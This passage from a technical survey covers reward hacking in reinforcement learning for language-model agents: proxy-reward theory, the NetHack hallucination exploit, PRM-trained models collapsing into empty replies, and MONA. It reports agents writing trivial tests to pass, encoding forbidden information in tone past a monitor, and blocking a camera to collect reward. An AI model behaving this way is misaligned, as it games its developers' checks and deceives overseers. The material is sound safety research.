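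*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a model that does use step rewards. Its agents can produce up to 192,000 tokens and take thousands of actions in one task, and the developers consider outcome rewards insufficient for runs of this length. The reward at each step is

α × process reward + β × speed reward + performance reward

The process reward penalises faults such as mixing languages or formatting a tool request incorrectly, and encourages well-structured reasoning. It is therefore dense, but it targets particular behaviours and doesn't estimate how close the agent is to success.

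The final training stage in *GLM-5* (2026) uses a dense signal of another kind. It replaces GRPO's advantage for each token with

log( teacher's probability of the token / current model's probability of the token )

The teachers are versions of the model from earlier training stages. If a teacher gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the current model gives it 0.25, the credit is log 2, or about 0.69. This credit helps the model recover skills it lost in later stages, but it is positive whenever a teacher gives the token a higher probability than the current model does, whether or not the token makes success more likely.

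Some research systems for agents use PRMs more directly. *RLAnything* (2026) trains the agent on both step scores and outcomes, and reports that its improved reward model alone gave a stronger training signal than the outcome reward. The researchers tested whether the step scores predicted the outcome and agreed with the majority vote of a stronger language model. Agreement in the second test may partly reflect mistakes the models share.

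*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) rewards each action with the final outcome plus the average of several independent PRM scores. It calculates advantages by comparing actions at the same step number in different attempts. By the tenth action, one agent may be close to finishing while another is lost, so an action can get a high advantage because the agent was already in a good position, even if the action itself was poor.

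## How agents come to exploit rewards that once correlated with value

A developer measures the correlation between reward and value on the states that some policy visited before or during training. Further training changes the policy, which then visits states the measurement doesn't cover. Training favours whatever earns a high score, including states where the score is too high by mistake, so these new states are not a random sample.

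### From a correlation of 0.99 to −0.99

Suppose a language model gives right answers, wrong answers, and polite evasions, and an AI judge scores them. The judge gives right answers a 1 and wrong answers a 0, which match their true rewards. It gives evasions a 2, although their true reward is 0. Before training, one answer in 1,000 is an evasion, and the rest are split almost evenly between right and wrong. The correlation between the scores and the true rewards is then 0.99.

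A simple model of training multiplies the probability of each kind of answer by exp(k × score) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A larger k means stronger optimisation of the score.

| k | Right answers | Evasions | Average score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 86.9% | 1.3% | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 88.7% | 9.7% | 1.08 | −0.69 |
| 6 | 55.2% | 44.6% | 1.45 | −0.99 |
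| 8 | 14.3% | 85.7% | 1.86 | −1.00 |

At first, training mainly replaces wrong answers with right ones. Once few wrong answers are left, the main choice is between right answers and evasions, and the judge scores evasions higher. The share of right answers peaks at about 92% and then falls, while the average score keeps rising. The correlation is already negative at k = 4, when 89% of answers are still right, so a falling correlation doesn't prove the agent has got worse.

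The judge's average error on the original answers is only 0.002, but an agent that fully optimises the score always evades and loses the whole reward. If evasions were a thousand times rarer at the start, the average error would be 0.000002 and the eventual loss would be the same. A low average error on the original data doesn't limit the loss unless the errors are small everywhere or the policy stays close to the data. In Jia and colleagues' bound, the factor C represents how far the policy is from the data, and in this example it is 1,000.

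Each token a language model adds creates a new state, so the number of possible states grows exponentially with the length of the text. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that a reward model must therefore score texts outside its training data, and that training the policy moves its outputs further and further from that data. They suggest that this helps explain why small changes in wording can change a score considerably.

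### How far a correlation can be trusted

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in terms of this change of states. A proxy is a reward that has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. By this definition, the model in the example is hacking the reward at k = 8, where its share of right answers has fallen well below the original 49.9%. At k = 6, it has lost most of its earlier improvement but is not yet hacking the reward.

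They prove a lower bound on the gain in true reward over the base policy:

(gain in true reward) / σ ≥ (1/r) × [ (gain in proxy reward) / σ̃ − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) ]

Here σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the base policy. The divergence χ² measures how much the new policy's visits differ from the base policy's. It is the ratio of each state-action pair's frequency under the new policy to its frequency under the base policy, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1. In the example, the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.38 at k = 4, where the actual gain is 0.39. At k = 8, the bound is negative, so it does not guarantee a gain.

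The theorem assumes that the new policy only enters states the base policy would enter and only takes actions the base policy would take there. It also requires a correlation with the true reward, not with a value function. In the earlier 30-step example, a perfect progress score had a correlation of only 0.31 with the sparse reward. The factor √(1 − r²) is then 0.95, so the penalty for moving away from the base policy is almost as large as for an uncorrelated score. A developer therefore can't relax this penalty just because a score correlates highly with V*.

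The theorem leads to a form of regularization, a penalty for moving away from the base policy. Training maximises

(proxy return) − λ√χ², with λ = σ̃√(1 − r²)

Developers of language models already use a similar penalty based on the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities. If an answer becomes 1,000 times more likely, the logarithm of that ratio is about 7, while χ² uses the ratio itself. The χ² penalty therefore discourages rare exploits much more strongly.

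The usual KL penalty also compares the actions taken in each state, not how often the agent reaches each state. Small changes in action can therefore add up to large changes in which states the agent reaches. If an agent has a 0.1% chance per step of entering a state it can't leave, it will enter that state in 18% of 200-step episodes. Raising the chance to 1% per step raises that share to 87%. Laidlaw and colleagues show a similar effect in a simulation of diabetes treatment where the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. One policy usually gives only slightly less insulin than the base policy, but it takes patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

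They tested the penalties in five environments. In one, a traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short journeys. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars blocked a motorway slip road, which kept the motorway fast but left cars stuck on the slip road. The table gives the true reward, and higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
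|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

For the chatbot, a whole response counts as one action, so penalising actions is the same as penalising visits. The results for the penalties use the best of several weights, which the researchers chose using the true reward. A developer who has only the proxy can't choose the weight this way or calculate r. In pandemic control, staying close to the base policy prevented a disaster but gave up most of the possible improvement.

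### A hallucinated oracle in NetHack

In one NetHack task, the agent gets a reward of 50 for finding the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down in the dungeon. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) combined this reward with an AI feedback reward based on Llama 2's comparisons of game messages. No earlier agent had made meaningful progress on the task without human demonstrations. The *Motif* agent succeeded about 30% of the time, but it almost never went below the first level.

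The agent survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, killed it and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters. The agent then stayed near a monster without attacking until the monster looked like the oracle, and the game environment counted this as success.

An agent trained on the task reward alone never found this loophole. Adding the AI feedback reward led the agent to survive long enough to reach it. Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, because the two rewards produce the unwanted behaviour only when combined. The flaw was in the task reward, so even a perfect correlation between the AI model's scores and skilled play would not have revealed it.

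When the researchers reworded the prompt for Llama 2 but kept its meaning very similar, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and find the real oracle. They also tried a stricter check that rejected any success during a hallucination, and the agent still did well, though its success rate was lower.

### Why summed scores reward planning without solving

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025; not the HuRL team) studied a case where the AI scores themselves were the problem. They trained a PRM on human labels from PRM800K, and it was good at finding errors (F1 of 57.5 on ProcessBench). They then used its scores to train language models on maths problems.

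The paper's example is a solution with nine steps. The first three plan the solution and the other six carry it out, with some mistakes. The usual method credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. The paper's alternative uses the lowest of these scores and gives no credit or penalty to steps after the worst one. The table shows the credit each method assigns before subtracting a baseline.

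| Step | PRM score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

Under the sum, training makes the planning steps more likely and the attempt to solve the problem less likely, so the model learns to plan without solving anything. The sum can also grow with every extra step, whereas adding a step can never raise the minimum. Training used a smooth version of the minimum that gives a little weight to the other low scores. In this example, the worst step gets about 82% of the weight.

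Training on the sum of the step scores collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged about 30% on five maths benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. Training on the minimum step score instead raised the average to 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from training on final answers alone. These results are from the best saved version of each model. Training on the process reward model (PRM) alone still failed at step 270, when its reward kept rising while the number of right answers fell sharply.

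The model learned to give empty or irrelevant responses, such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." The process reward model (PRM) reads from left to right, so its score for such a step can't depend on whether a solution follows. Using the minimum step score as the reward doesn't prevent this, because a response with one harmless step has no bad step to lower the minimum.

In another version, the researchers subtracted a baseline equal to the other responses' average score per step. This penalised responses with many steps, so the model learned to put its whole solution into one very long step.

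### What other remedies can and can't correct

Collecting fresh judgements during training directly addresses the change of states. In the evasion example, a developer who checks 1,000 answers before training will find about one evasion, while the same check at k = 4 will find about 97. The NetHack agents that trained without a visit count needed fresh comparisons for this reason. But new judgements only help if the judge recognises the exploit, and they reinforce the error if the judge makes the same mistake again.

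*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses outcomes to avoid relying on the judge alone. It alternates between training the policy and training the PRM, which learns to score solutions written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet higher and the current policy's failed attempts lower. An exploit that leads to wrong answers should therefore lose its high score once the policy starts using it.

Alternating training was unstable in early experiments. Adding the model's own correct solutions to the expert examples made it more stable. In the paper's main results, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 33.5% on maths benchmarks, compared with 31.7% with outcome rewards alone. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 41.6%, compared with 38.4%. Training the smaller model took 13.3 hours instead of 9.

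These gains don't show how much updating the PRM helped. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues froze the finished PRM and used it without outcome rewards to train a new model. The new model did about as well as one trained on outcomes, so a fixed PRM doesn't always cause collapse within a normal training run.

Rewarding changes in score stops an agent from gaining by waiting, but not from seeking out a state that scores too high. Fitting a score to many judgements removes some random errors. In Lin and colleagues' grid world with one lock, fitting raised accuracy to 74%, from 65% for Mixtral's own rankings. But agents exploit consistent errors, which fitting doesn't remove. Potential-based shaping protects against these exploits, but only if the original reward is sound, which it wasn't in the oracle task.

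Averaging the scores also removes the incentive to add steps just to raise a total. To reduce reward hacking, Wu and colleagues use averages when they train the PRM. But when the average is the policy's reward, harmless steps can hide a bad one. If nine steps score 0.9 and one scores −0.9, the average is 0.72. Adding ten more steps that score 0.9 raises the average to 0.81 without correcting the mistake, while the minimum stays at −0.9.

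The minimum has the opposite weakness, since one mistakenly low score can decide the reward. If a PRM wrongly gives a low score to 2% of correct steps, a correct 50-step solution has a 64% chance of receiving at least one such score. This makes the minimum less attractive for long agent tasks than for short maths solutions.

A developer can also combine the step rewards with an outcome reward. Wu and colleagues gave the PRM's reward a weight of 0.05 or 0.1 relative to the outcome. At 0.05, an exploit that produces a wrong answer must score over 20 points higher on the PRM than a right answer to earn more total reward. If step scores lie between −1 and 1, the average or minimum scores of two solutions can differ by at most 2, but their sums over 50 steps can differ by 100. An outcome reward therefore gives much better protection when the combined step reward has a fixed range that doesn't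 grow with the number of steps.

The results from Cheng and colleagues fit this reasoning. They supplied known answers for about 800 of 8,000 problems, but training on summed scores still collapsed at step 25. When they trained on the minimum score instead, the same 800 answers kept training stable and raised average accuracy from 49.3% to 53.3%. Almost all of that gain comes from one small competition, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. Without that competition, the average rose only from 45.4% to 46.0%, so the stability is better evidence for the outcome reward than the final scores are.

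Outcome checks can fail too. When the researchers doubled the weight of the PRM's scores for another model, training collapsed at step 365. The model had begun to write long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker marked correct, and the first of these appeared only five updates before the collapse. Giving such solutions no reward hardly helped, because the model produced forms of repetition that the filter didn't detect.

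### Optimising one step at a time

All these remedies still let the agent learn from rewards many steps ahead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that possibility. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each action only on

(immediate reward) + (overseer's approval)

The overseer, a person or an AI model, estimates how much each action improves the agent's prospects. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose individual steps look useful to the overseer.

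Suppose an agent can disable a sensor now, which brings no immediate reward, and collect an undeserved reward of 10 later. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes the 10 back to the action that disabled the sensor. Under MONA, that action's only reward is the overseer's approval of it, so the agent has no reason to learn it unless the overseer approves. An overseer who sees no benefit in disabling the sensor can withhold approval without recognising the plan as harmful.

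Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this claim using a causal diagram. A MONA agent choosing an action has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. The result covers only the incentives from training, so the agent could still follow harmful plans for other reasons. It can also still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action, or by exploiting a reward within a single step.

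Under this method, a myopic agent rewarded with V* scores in the key-and-door task doesn't wait at the open door, because it compares only the immediate scores, 1.11 for advancing and 1.00 for waiting. But the overseer's scores now have to rank the available actions correctly, so the earlier scorer, which had a correlation of 0.99 but got every choice wrong, would be a very bad overseer.

HuRL has almost the same form when λ is 0. Its bias bound is then ε/(1 − γ)², or 100ε for a discount of 0.9, which shows how much training with a short horizon depends on accurate scores. Unlike HuRL, MONA keeps the horizon short throughout training, because learning from later rewards could also teach the agent to exploit them.

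The researchers tested MONA in three environments. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. An AI judge rewarded tests for being correct, but not for covering the whole problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests and poor code that passed them. MONA used the same rewards but didn't pass the second step's reward back to the first step. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote code that did better on separate, thorough tests. Each method had ten runs.

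In the second environment, the model had to summarise a case without revealing a forbidden piece of information, then make a decision based on the summary. With ordinary training, it learned to convey the information through the summary's tone, and a monitor failed to detect this. With MONA, it reached roughly the best score possible without the forbidden information, and changing that information didn't affect its decisions.

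In the third, an agent on a grid was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and collect a reward for both. With perfect approval, the myopic agent pushed in a single box, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task. Even with a lot of noise, agents with some horizons completed the task without learning to block the camera.

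MONA keeps agents from learning some good strategies along with the harmful ones. An overseer is unlikely to approve a brilliant move that no expert understands, such as AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol. For this reason, and because people could still detect most reward hacking, the researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. Developers also have to make the steps small enough for the overseer to judge, which may be difficult when agents are very capable.

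The approval must also not depend on what happens after the action. In the decision task, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model complete each attempt and used the result as approval. The model again learned to pass on the forbidden information, because summaries that contained it led the frozen copy to better-scoring decisions. Approval therefore cannot come from Monte Carlo estimates, the most direct way to measure a value function, because they measure value under the reward as the developer wrote it, including any mistakes. In the programming task, an accurate forecast of that reward would give the trivial tests high approval, because code that passes them earns a high reward.
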